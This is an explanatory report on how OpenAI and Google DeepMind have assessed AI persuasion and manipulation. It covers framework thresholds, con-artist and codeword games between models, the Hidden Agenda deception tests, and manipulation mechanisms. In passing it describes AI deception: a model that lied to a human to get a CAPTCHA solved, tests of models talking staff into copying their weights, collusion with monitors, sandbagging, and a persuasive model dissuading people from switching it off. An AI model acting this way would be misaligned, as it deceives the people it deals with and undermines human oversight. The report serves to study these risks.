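# How AI developers have treated persuasion and manipulation as a risk of advanced AI

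## OpenAI makes persuasion a tracked risk, 2023 to early 2025

Several developers of advanced AI publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These capabilities usually include help with biological or chemical weapons, help with hacking, and the ability to operate outside human control. Some developers have also listed the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour. Others have addressed it through rules on what customers may not do with a product, or have left it out of their frameworks. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, listed persuasion as a risk in December 2023 and dropped the category in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

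Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it; researchers at Google DeepMind studied its mechanisms in 2024. For example, a doctor persuades a patient to take a drug by explaining a test result, while a caller manipulates a pensioner into wiring money by inventing a deadline that makes them panic. OpenAI's 2023 category covered both. The company set out to measure how strongly a model could influence people, whatever the means, and put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) under the same heading.

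OpenAI first listed persuasion as a risk category in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023. The other three categories were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to take actions and acquire resources by itself. The document covered only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or of severe harm to or the death of many people. Persuasion could cause such damage only indirectly, by influencing people such as voters, officials or an employee with a password. OpenAI mentioned elections, control over nation-states and the extraction of secrets, and described its four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

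The argument for including persuasion rested largely on cost. OpenAI observed that strong persuasion is rare and takes a great deal of human effort, as in a campaigner's conversation with one voter or a highly polished podcast, while a model could produce everything up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. On this view, even a merely competent model would change the situation, because it would remove the labour that has kept large campaigns and frauds expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently gone further, forecasting on Twitter that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general intelligence, as The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* reported.

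### The four levels

OpenAI defined persuasive capability by the level of human persuasive content that a model could "commoditize", or make plentiful and nearly free. It set four levels and gave a reason for each.

| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect, so a flood of them changes almost nothing |
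| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a conversation with a randomly assigned person | Significant help to biased journalism, voter-turnout campaigns and ordinary scams, much like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Content with the measured persuasive effect of a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
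| Critical | Content strong enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A superhuman threat, useful for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Most of the range of human persuasive skill lies between "medium", the level of an ordinary op-ed, and "high", the level of a person who changes a whole country. Good trial lawyers, successful advertisers and popular preachers all fall in that gap. OpenAI did not define "change agent", name one, or explain how to measure a national figure's effect, although its wording required an empirical comparison between that effect and a model's output. In the cybersecurity category, by contrast, the "high" level depended on things a tester can observe, such as a model developing a working exploit against a well-defended target without human help. OpenAI acknowledged that its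 thresholds from "medium" upward were speculative in all four categories and said it would refine them.

The three lower levels compare a model's content with human content of a given quality, and a model could reach any of them by honest argument. The "critical" level instead measures whether people act against their own interest, which is much closer to manipulation.

### The rules attached to a rating

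OpenAI would rate each model twice, before and after adding mitigations (safeguards such as training it to refuse certain requests). The tests before mitigation would use tailored prompts and specially trained variants to find the worst the model could do. After mitigation, a model had to rate "medium" or below to be deployed and "high" or below to be developed further. A "high" rating before mitigation also required OpenAI to strengthen its security so that nobody could steal the model and run it without the safeguards. If a model rated "critical" before mitigation, OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start on tasks at that level unless explicitly instructed to.

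The framework's binding rules began only at the level of national influence. OpenAI could release a model rated "medium" with no further safeguard, even though by its own account such a model could affect politics, marketing and fraud as a large hired workforce would. OpenAI treated that much harm as tolerable, or at least as a matter for other policies.

OpenAI illustrated the procedure with an imagined, newly trained model that reaches "high" in persuasion. The Preparedness team, which runs the tests, includes the result and the evidence for it in its monthly report. Once the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, accepts the evidence, OpenAI may not continue with deployment until mitigations bring the model down to "medium". It must also protect the model from theft by groups likely to want it, which would probably include foreign disinformation groups.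 The team works out mitigations with other departments, and the advisory group agrees to them. The chair sends the plan to OpenAI's leadership for a final decision and copies the board of directors, which can overrule the leadership but does not in this example. Through the rest of development, the team keeps testing the model with and without the mitigations, and it stays at "medium" with them and "high" without them. If OpenAI can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor confirms this, and OpenAI releases the model.

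OpenAI did not describe the mitigations in this example, and mitigation is the hard part of dealing with persuasion. A developer can train a model to refuse a fairly narrow set of questions about pathogens, but a persuasive essay on tax policy looks the same whether a student or a propagandist requested it. A model that wrote only weak essays would be a worse product for everyone. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI listed general measures, including refusals, removing material from the training data, and releasing a model only to trusted users. Restricting release would at least avoid having to tell the propagandist's essay from the student's, but it would keep the model from the public.

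The document also contained an illustrative scorecard for a fictional model, rated "medium" in persuasion before mitigation and "low" afterwards. Under that rating, OpenAI listed nine kinds of evidence, with "X%" and "Y%" in place of real results. Testers would measure whether articles written by the model changed people's views on a political issue more than human articles did, and whether a long-running conversation with a digital "friend" did so more than one with a real person. They would count donations to a charity, installations of a browser extension, and employees who entered their login details on a fake site after a phishing email. They would check whether a biology laboratory approved subtly dangerous research proposals that a model had submitted. They would also test whether a model could get OpenAI's own employees to run code with a hidden backdoor, or to copy its weights, the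 numerical files that make up a trained model, to a new location. The last item was monitoring real users for political misuse.

Still, the list shows how broadly OpenAI saw the risk at the start. Most of the tests counted people's actions, such as giving money or typing a password, and the test on weights reflected the fear that a model might use persuasion to escape its developer's control.

### Tests on people: GPT-4o

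OpenAI published its ratings in system cards, the reports a developer releases with a model to describe its safety tests. The scores below are for models from 2024 and early 2025. They show how the category worked in practice but don't indicate what current systems can do.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, reports the most ambitious of the published experiments. For text, OpenAI had participants read GPT-4o's articles on selected political topics or discuss the topics with a GPT-4o chatbot. It then compared the effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional human writers. Overall, the model's articles and conversations were no more persuasive than the human-written articles, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve instances. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, this result placed text marginally within the "medium" risk category.

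GPT-4o could also hold spoken conversations, and OpenAI's outside testers worried that false claims might be more convincing in an emotive voice. The company therefore ran a separate voice study with over 3,800 participants in US states with safe Senate races, presumably to avoid tipping a close one. Participants either listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, with an AI or a human voice, and OpenAI measured the shift in their hypothetical party preferences. The AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones. OpenAI surveyed participants again a week later and reported remaining effects of 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, both close to zero. After this second survey, it played them recordings that argued for the other side, to undo any influence. It rated the persuasion risk from voice "low".

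This study was more relevant to elections than OpenAI's later tests because it used real people, included human speakers as a baseline and measured effects after a delay. But it measured hypothetical preferences rather than votes, and one clip or conversation is little exposure compared with months of contact.

The text result raised GPT-4o's overall rating to "medium." A model's overall rating was that of its highest category, and GPT-4o was narrowly "medium" in persuasion and "low" in the other three categories.

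### Arguments from Reddit: o1

OpenAI (2024) published a system card on 5 December 2024 for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The card included four persuasion tests, two of which relied on human judges.

The first drew on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to change their mind. Posters award a "delta" to replies that succeed. OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read posts with either a human or a model reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 evaluations. The published score is the probability that a randomly chosen model reply received a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply, which OpenAI interpreted as the model's percentile among humans.

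o1 scored between roughly 80% and 90%, and so did the older GPT-4o and two smaller or earlier relatives of o1. OpenAI reserved the description "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th percentile and concluded that o1 had human-level persuasive ability, did not outperform top human writers, and fell short of "high". It rated the model "medium".

There are several reasons to read this result cautiously. The evaluators were not the people who had posted the opinions, and they graded how persuasive a reply seemed. Nobody measured whether a reply changed anyone's belief, although the forum's own delta system records this for human replies. The comparison group was Reddit commenters, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model matched a "country-wide change agent", the standard that OpenAI had set for "high". The test also failed to separate the models from one another.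 When a score of this type is already near 90%, even a much stronger successor has little room to score higher.

In the second test, human subjects saw two short political messages by different models, written from the same prompt and for the same side, and picked the one they would find more persuasive on social media. The prompts called for a range of tactics, including sarcasm, disparagement and logical argument. Before mitigation, o1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o, with a win rate of 47.1%. The released version has no score because OpenAI's safety training led it to refuse the task. The training worked as a mitigation for persuasion, but it made the model refuse to write such messages no matter who was asking.

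### Models against models: MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

The remaining two tests had no human participants. In MakeMePay, two language models converse, one playing a con artist and the other the victim, or "mark". OpenAI told the con artist to manipulate the mark into making a payment, and told the mark that it had just received $100 and should use it rationally. GPT-4o always played the mark. Over 1,000 conversations, OpenAI measured how often the con artist received any money and what share of the total $100,000 it obtained.

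The released o1 got a payment in 27% of conversations, three percentage points more than the version without mitigations. But it obtained only 4% of the money, one point less than the unmitigated version. It averaged about $15 per successful con. OpenAI had found that mitigations significantly reduced both figures in the earlier o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, but it called their effect on o1 less clear.

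In MakeMeSay, one model receives a codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get a second model to say it in conversation without becoming suspicious. The second model, again GPT-4o, learns about the game only at the end, when it has to guess the codeword. The first model wins only if its partner has said the word and cannot identify it, and it breaks the rules if it uses the word first. OpenAI played 32 games for each codeword. It liked the test partly because an instruction to play a game breaks no usage policy, so safety training does not interfere with the measurement.

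OpenAI said the o1 series outperformed GPT-4o by about 20% and that success in the game appeared to correlate with model intelligence. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reported that o1 succeeded about 50% of the time before mitigation and about 40% after.

Results from early 2025 complicate that remark. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* lists o3-mini, a small reasoning model, as the company's best performer, with a success rate of 62%. Deep research, a system that searches the web and writes long reports, won only 24% of its games and did worse than the older GPT-4o, although it beat earlier models on several difficult tests of biological knowledge. The order was different in MakeMePay, where deep research received a payment in 36% of conversations and o1 in 27%. OpenAI ran deep research without web browsing in both games. A skill that varies this much between two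 games of deception may depend heavily on the rules or on a model's style of conversation. It is also hard to infer from either game how a model would fare with a person, because GPT-4o played the victim and has its own weaknesses, and the $100 it was given was imaginary.

OpenAI rated o3-mini "medium" for persuasion in its system card. The company had run two persuasion tests with human judges on a nearly finished version of the model, and it decided that the conclusions still held for the released version, which had slightly more training. OpenAI (2025) found no significant increase in safety risk over its existing models for GPT-4.5, a larger general-purpose model released as a research preview on 27 February 2025.

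### Deep research and OpenAI's doubts about its tests

Deep research scored in the same 80–90% band on the Reddit test as its predecessors, and OpenAI again rated it "medium", but with a different justification. It granted that the system wrote impressive structured arguments, while noting that it was slow, used a lot of computing power and had low usage limits, so anyone planning a mass campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. This fits the 2023 reasoning that the danger lay in persuasion at almost no cost. But the argument applies only to one product at one time, since prices fall and a company can raise its usage limits when it chooses. It also shows how much the rating had come to depend on judgement, with test scores as only one input.

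In the same card OpenAI said that it was reconsidering its approach. It wrote that real persuasion risks depend not only on the ability to generate persuasive content but also on how someone tailors it to individuals, distributes it at scale and presents it to people over time. The influence operations that OpenAI had caught on its platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. A single reply to a stranger's post involves neither, and a game between two models cannot show an effect on human beliefs. Of the experiments in the GPT-4o, o1 and deep research cards, only the GPT-4o voice study included a follow-up with participants, after just one week. None measured the effect on a population in which many people repeatedly see persuasive content from several sides and discuss it with each other. The persuasion sections of those cards also contain no results for the phishing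 test or the attempts to talk employees into copying model weights, both of which OpenAI had sketched in 2023.

It is unclear whether these concerns delayed the release of deep research through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies build a model into their own software. An API is also the natural tool for anyone who wants to automate a persuasion campaign. The card on OpenAI's current site does not connect persuasion with the timing of the API release. OpenAI later opened the API to its deep research models, the versions of o3 and o4-mini already in use in ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. That sequence is equally compatible with a delay over persuasion and an ordinary commercial decision to launch in ChatGPT first.

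## Google DeepMind's 2024 research on how AI persuades and manipulates

While OpenAI was measuring how strongly its models could persuade people, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were also studying how models persuade. They published three papers on the subject in spring 2024. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Phuong and colleagues, described tests of persuasion and deception with human participants. The other two, both from April, covered the ethics of AI assistants and the psychological mechanisms of AI persuasion.

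### Tests with human participants

Google ran tests of this kind on Gemma 2, a family of fairly small language models that anyone can download. The August report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes studies with paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. In the Hidden Agenda tasks, which measure deception, participants expected a generic chatbot that would help them learn new things, but the model was trying to get them to take a particular action. The version with 27 billion parameters got 34% of participants to click a link, 9% to find a piece of information and 11% to run code. Running code at a chatbot's suggestion on an office computer could be enough to let an intruder in.

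In another test, Money Talks, the model tried to persuade participants to give to charity, and Google recorded the average amount they agreed to donate. In Charm Offensive, Google asked 100 participants whether they saw human traits in the model, such as being funny.

A fourth test, Web of Lies, measured only changes in belief, again with 100 participants. Gemma 2 was significantly weaker than human persuaders at convincing people of a wrong answer. However, the estimates are rough. The human persuaders' figures were 20% (±13 percentage points) in one direction and 23% (±14 percentage points) in the other.

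These results describe a small model from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. They also don't show how the model succeeded. A participant who clicked the link may have been curious about the topic, or the model may have lied about where the link led.

### Five kinds of influence

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a book-length paper by more than fifty authors, includes a chapter on how AI assistants can influence people. The paper covers assistants that plan and carry out tasks for a user, and that people might come to use as tutors, counsellors or companions.

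The paper distinguishes five kinds of influence, including rational persuasion, manipulation and deception. Rational persuasion appeals to a person's reason, as when an assistant recommends exercise by explaining how it helps the heart. Manipulation typically bypasses reason. For example, a fitness assistant designed to keep people engaged might hide the risks of too much exercise and urge a self-conscious user to keep going to look good on a date. Deception aims to produce a false belief. Language models often state falsehoods, but according to the paper, it is doubtful that a model literally intends to mislead anyone.

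Coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative. A chatbot can't use physical force, but it could make threats or blackmail someone. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances, as when someone with plenty of water charges a traveller dying of thirst a very high price for a drink. Both are better off after the sale, so exploitation doesn't always leave its victim worse off. An online casino does something similar if it identifies gambling addicts from their betting patterns and offers them free bets as they are about to leave.

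These categories can overlap, and in the paper's account even rational persuasion can cause harm, because sound reasons can still lead someone to a bad result. A more unusual worry concerns choices such as becoming a parent, where people cannot know beforehand what the experience will be like or how it will change what they want. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi has argued that in such cases even good arguments may interfere with a person's right to find out who they will become. On that view, an assistant should be cautious about advising people to have children, however good its reasons.

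To judge a particular case, the researchers consider harm, autonomy and dignity. They then look at what whoever is exerting the influence wants, whether the other person can notice it, who has more power, who gains, and what the relationship leads people to expect. Customers expect a sales pitch in a shop, for example, but the same pitch is harder to defend when it comes from an assistant that the user treats as a friend or therapist.

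### Why a long-lived assistant raises the stakes

Unlike a search engine, which usually just answers a question, an assistant may talk to the same person for years and remember what they said. People normally come to trust each other through this kind of repeated contact. The assistant may also learn what makes the person anxious. Because it can help with many things, someone who first used it to organise a calendar may later ask it about money or their marriage, without noticing that these conversations call for different safeguards.

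Gabriel and colleagues add that the relationship between a user and an assistant is one-sided. A friend who manipulates you risks your anger and the loss of your trust, but these sanctions don't work on an assistant because it has no feelings to hurt. Leaving may also be difficult. When Luka removed some features from its companion chatbot, Replika, in 2023, some users felt that they had lost their best friend. Users can also depend on an assistant for practical help. If a visually impaired person decides not to join a navigation support programme because an assistant already does the job, they are left without support when the company discontinues the assistant.

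The paper recommends that developers never deliberately design an assistant to create emotional dependence, for instance by having it tell users that it missed them. It suggests that developers explore tests for such dependence and learn from therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance. It also calls for research on how users can renew their consent over time, since few people can foresee years of effects when they first accept the terms of service. It adds that a company that withdraws a service people depend on should take steps to limit the harm.

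The chapter on influence has more specific proposals. Developers could make assistants use phrases such as "I feel" less often, limit memory and personalisation, check users' ages, remind people to take breaks, and make it easy to compare claims with outside sources. They could also train an assistant to tell users when it is trying to influence them and how. Some of these measures would make a product less useful, and the authors acknowledge this about limits on memory. Disclosure can also fail if it is selective. For example, a fitness assistant might truthfully say that it is working to improve a user's health but omit that it is also working to keep them in the app. The authors tested none of these measures, and their main recommendation on influence is further research.

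### Harm from the outcome and harm from the process

Several of the same researchers examined the subject in more detail that month in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024). They set aside coercion and exploitation and divided persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. They defined both as likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Neither definition requires intent, which avoids the question of whether a model can have it.

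The paper then distinguishes two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what a person is led to believe or do. For example, an assistant might use good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. Process harm comes from how the person is influenced, and it damages their autonomy even if the outcome is good. Rational persuasion can therefore cause only outcome harm, while manipulation causes process harm and may also cause outcome harm.

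El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm for five reasons. Technology companies already had rules aimed at harmful outcomes, such as bans on encouraging self-harm, but had done less about manipulation itself. Outcomes also depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Outcomes have many causes, which makes them harder for a developer to control. Manipulation leaves people less able to choose well, so reducing it should also prevent many bad outcomes. Chatbots make the problem more pressing because they can adjust to a user's replies and work in small steps over a long conversation.

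Their remaining reason is that people agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than they do about which outcomes are harmful. That is probably true of the principle, but individual cases are less clear. The researchers accept that other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong. Many people would forgive a friend who used a guilt trip to stop them from driving home drunk.

### Six mechanisms

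The paper lists six mechanisms of persuasion, along with the model features that contribute to each, and ranks the mechanisms by their risk of process harm. The researchers chose the mechanisms through a literature review and workshops with academics, and they describe the list as a starting point.

Deception and lack of transparency rank near the top. The contributing features are a model's ability to give believable answers in any context, produce realistic synthetic content without a label, misrepresent its identity, and sound like an expert without having the knowledge. OpenAI reported that a language model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to be a visually impaired human.

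The researchers give the same high ranking to what they call manipulative strategies. These include pressuring people to conform, stirring up fear or guilt, gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality), turning groups against each other, scapegoating, making threats, and making empty promises of reward. For example, a chatbot might threaten to end the conversation unless the user does what it asks.

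Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to a machine, is one of three mechanisms that carry an intermediate risk. A model encourages it by having a human name or role, calling itself "I", simulating emotion or speaking expressively. An avatar or robot can add a face, gaze, gestures and touch. A lonely user may come to see a chatbot with a name and a warm voice as a friend, and the paper cites evidence that human-like appeals work especially well on people looking for social connection.

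A model can build trust and rapport with users through politeness, apparent shared interests, mimicry, flattery, statements about their relationship, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. A model that accepts a user's wrong arithmetic answer may become more likeable, and people tend to agree more readily to requests from someone they like.

A model can also change the environment in which people make choices. It may offer a starting figure that anchors their judgement, set a default, add an unattractive option as a decoy, present a choice as a gain or a loss, or mention only the convenient facts. Patients may see a treatment differently when they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate, although both rates come from the same data.

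Personalisation ranks lowest among the mechanisms. It relies on a model's ability to remember earlier conversations, use personal data, and adapt to a user's preferences, views, personality or mood. An assistant that recommends the train might mention speed to a traveller in a hurry and emissions to one who worries about the climate. Both arguments are honest, and choosing the relevant one is part of good advice. But the assistant could use the same knowledge to identify which users are most easily frightened, so the low ranking holds only when personalisation is not combined with the other mechanisms.

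The ranking is the researchers' judgement, and they say it "is not an exact science". Much of their evidence comes from psychology and robotics, and it is uncertain how strongly each mechanism works in a text conversation with a chatbot.

### A case of financial advice

In an invented case that illustrates the scheme, a retired teacher asks her bank's assistant what to do with £40,000 in savings, and the bank wants to sell her its own investment fund. The assistant has built up her trust over months of chats. It remembers that rising prices worry her, so it tells her that she gets poorer every month she waits, which combines personalisation with fear and presents waiting as a loss. It says that most people her age have already moved their money, which puts pressure on her to conform. It shows her the fund beside a much worse one, a decoy that makes the first look like a bargain. It doesn't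 mention the charge for withdrawing money within five years or the bank's interest in the sale.

If the advice is good and she never needs the money early, she ends up richer and suffers no economic harm. She still suffers process harm, because she decided out of fear and without the relevant facts. She would probably have bought a bad fund just as readily. If the advice is bad, perhaps because her roof leaks the next year and she has to pay the withdrawal charge, she also suffers economic harm and probably a good deal of distress.

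If the assistant instead explains the fees, risks and alternatives honestly and she chooses the same fund, there is no process harm, but she may still lose money. El-Sayed and colleagues note that chatbots may give inaccurate financial advice or fail to allow for changes in income or interest rates, and that they don't ask for clarification. An honest assistant that never asks whether she will need the money soon could cost her as much as a manipulative one. A bank would have to check for manipulation and also count customers' losses to catch both this case and the earlier one, in which the teacher was manipulated but got lucky.

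### Tested and untested safeguards

The paper reviews several ways for developers to reduce manipulation, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.

| Safeguard | State in April 2024 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and monitoring | Automated tests such as OpenAI's MakeMeSay existed; Google DeepMind was developing tests with paid participants | Participants must not anticipate the persuasion, and testers must protect their well-being |
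| Prompting a model not to manipulate | Proposed | Cheap, but fragile and unpredictable |
| Prompting a model to detect manipulation | Researchers had tried the method on hate speech and social bias; its use on manipulation was a proposal | People can find ways around such detectors |
| Trained manipulation classifiers | Jigsaw, a Google unit, had built some for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation | The paper gives no accuracy figures |
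| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Researchers had tested it for general alignment with human preferences; its use against manipulation was a proposal | Raters may miss manipulation or reward it |
| Interpretability | Researchers had tried to build lie detectors; a manipulation detector was a proposal | Large models are hard to understand, and the existing detectors had serious limitations |

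Jigsaw's classifiers came closest to a working defence. A developer could use them to filter a model's output or to penalise manipulative answers during training. They show that a program can look for particular techniques, but without accuracy figures it is impossible to tell how many manipulative passages they miss or how many honest ones they block. Fearmongering in a paragraph is presumably also easier to recognise than a gradual change of emphasis over a year of conversations.

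Training on human feedback could reward manipulation instead of removing it, because flattery that works on users may also work on the people who rate the answers. The researchers suggest that other AI systems could help raters by criticising an answer or pointing out manipulation. Interpretability might avoid the problem altogether, because in principle it doesn't depend on anyone judging a manipulative text, but in 2024 most interpretability work used smaller models and isolated only specific behaviours.

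The authors recommend automated tests as the main evaluation method because they are easy to run at scale, and studies of real people to check that the automated results reflect human judgement. In one planned study, a model would try to persuade participants to download a harmless fake virus. The study would realistically measure how often people comply, and the authors also hoped to use the most persuasive parts of the transcripts to train better classifiers.

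### Measuring the method or the effect

Measuring only how far beliefs move is much simpler. Researchers ask for an opinion before and after a conversation and compare the two, without having to agree on what counts as manipulation. OpenAI's four levels from 2023 also focused on the strength of an effect, at least up to "high". But when a test measures only belief change, a model that corrects a false belief about vaccines with good evidence can get the same score as one that creates a false belief with invented evidence.

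Web of Lies partly avoids this problem because its questions have right and wrong answers, so it can show whether a model leads people towards a falsehood. This approach doesn't work for most political and personal questions, which have no agreed answer. It also misses manipulation in favour of the truth, as when someone accepts a correct claim only because a chatbot has frightened them.

Labelling the mechanisms deals with these cases but leads to disputes about the labels. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach may cite sound evidence and shame a client about their body in the same conversation. If an assistant says that most people of the user's age have already had a medical screening, one rater may see a useful fact and another pressure to conform. Every summary leaves something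 out, so raters also have to decide when an omission becomes cherry-picking. Labels also don't show whether a message persuaded anyone, since one full of scare tactics may convince nobody.

Researchers can combine the two by recording what people believe or do and then examining the conversations that changed their minds. But people must still decide which conversations were manipulative, and they will sometimes disagree. Google DeepMind (2026) used the same distinction in a later study with human participants, under the names beneficial persuasion and harmful manipulation.

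## OpenAI drops the category in April 2025, and outsiders respond

In early 2025, OpenAI wrote in its system card for deep research that it was reconsidering how it tested persuasion. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it measures before releasing a model.

### What version 2 changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two lists of capabilities. One list, the Tracked Categories, has three entries: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI measures these capabilities in every covered model and sets thresholds that trigger safeguards.

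The new Research Categories cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the conditions for tracking. OpenAI promised to study how each could cause harm, work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible. The categories include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, and nuclear and radiological capabilities, which were on the main list in 2023. They don't include persuasion, which is no longer a tracked category either.

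OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. A "high" capability was now one that significantly increased existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI had to have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with that capability. A "critical" capability was one that opened an unprecedented route to such harm, and it required safeguards during development as well.

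The new version defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 definition of catastrophic risk was nearly the same, with the same dollar figure but "many" people instead of thousands. In 2023, OpenAI had believed that persuasion could cause harm that severe.

### The five criteria

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework by Meta.

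| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible scenario in this area would cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those actors, using the tools of 2021 |
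| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists |

OpenAI gave its reasons for removing persuasion in a single paragraph. It said that many of the challenges require systemic or societal solutions, that the framework covers only what it defines as severe harms, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't say which criteria they fail. The answer may differ between the "high" and "critical" levels set in 2023. A model at the "high" level would have the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and one at the "critical" level could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

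A model at either level could plausibly cause severe harm. A model with the influence of a national leader could convince much of a country to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic. A model at the "critical" level could talk an engineer into disabling a chemical plant's safety system. Nobody has shown that such a model is possible, but OpenAI notes in the framework that harms which have never happened may still call for significant safeguards.

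OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion is much stronger on measurement. Its tests had been poor at telling models apart, and it had never said how to measure the "high" level. To test the "critical" level directly, researchers would have to try to talk people into seriously harming their own interests. Version 2 also put more weight on automated tests, which can keep up with frequent releases more easily than large studies of human participants can. However, OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously. Measurement problems are a good reason to stop tracking persuasion, but they don't explain why OpenAI left it off the research list.

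Whether persuasion meets the severity criterion depends on the risk level. OpenAI had justified the "high" threshold in 2023 by the danger to elections, but its definition of severe harm doesn't mention damage to democracy. A stolen election would count only if it led to mass casualties or enormous economic losses. This supports removing the category, at least for political persuasion. Fraud could cause large enough losses through a huge number of small thefts, and OpenAI didn't specify whether the losses must come from one event. At the "critical" level, it is hard to see how persuasion could fail the criterion, since a model could influence people who control weapons and dangerous materials.

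The "high" level could qualify as net new even though demagogues and state propaganda existed before 2021, because an outcome can also count as new if AI makes it much cheaper or puts it within reach of different people. OpenAI had argued in 2023 that a model would make persuasion almost free, and a small group that could buy influence like a national leader's for the price of a software subscription would be a new kind of actor. The "critical" level would be new because it describes something no human can do.

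OpenAI's best argument is probably the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Opinions usually change slowly, and opponents can answer a campaign while it is still running. Journalists can expose it, and voters can reverse their decision at the next election, although they may have to live with the result for years.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) that this was the only criterion that could technically explain the exclusion. He agreed that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out. But he argued that people have to want a remedy before they look for one, and a persuasive enough model could convince them that they don't need it. It could also convince them, and perhaps other AI systems, that it wasn't especially persuasive. He expected this problem to begin well below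 the "critical" level.

His argument works better for "critical" than for "high". Even a very influential politician has opponents, and many people never listen to him, so a model with similar influence would leave plenty of people able to object. At the "critical" level that protection is much weaker, because the model could also win over the people who would have to switch it off, if they talked to it.

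### What remained in the framework

OpenAI's 2023 category also covered deception and social engineering, and version 2 kept both as parts of Research Categories. Social engineering now comes under Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model attacking a company might need to trick an employee into revealing a password, and OpenAI counts this as part of the attack. Deception comes under Undermining Safeguards, which also covers a model colluding with the models that supervise it or planting weaknesses in safety code.

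These entries cover a model that deceives people to complete an attack or escape control. They don't cover a chatbot that frightens a pensioner into a bad investment, or a consultant who uses a model to mislead voters.

The Research Categories also offer weak protection. OpenAI set no thresholds for them and listed only "potential" responses. For example, if a model is capable of Long-range Autonomy and also rates "high" in a Tracked Category, OpenAI may require a report on its safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, observed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure these capabilities. He added that OpenAI's section on misalignment doesn't really consider a model that undermines its own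 safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish test results only for the Tracked Categories, so the framework doesn't oblige it to report how well a model deceives people.

### The substitutes

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, which it listed in the framework and in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). One was the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The February 2025 edition, which the framework cites, includes the rule "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views." Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows that this is a platform-level rule, which ranks above instructions from users and from companies that build products on the model. But the rule covers only targeted manipulation of political views. A dishonest sales pitch would be prohibited only if it broke another rule, such as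 the one that requires the model to comply with the law.

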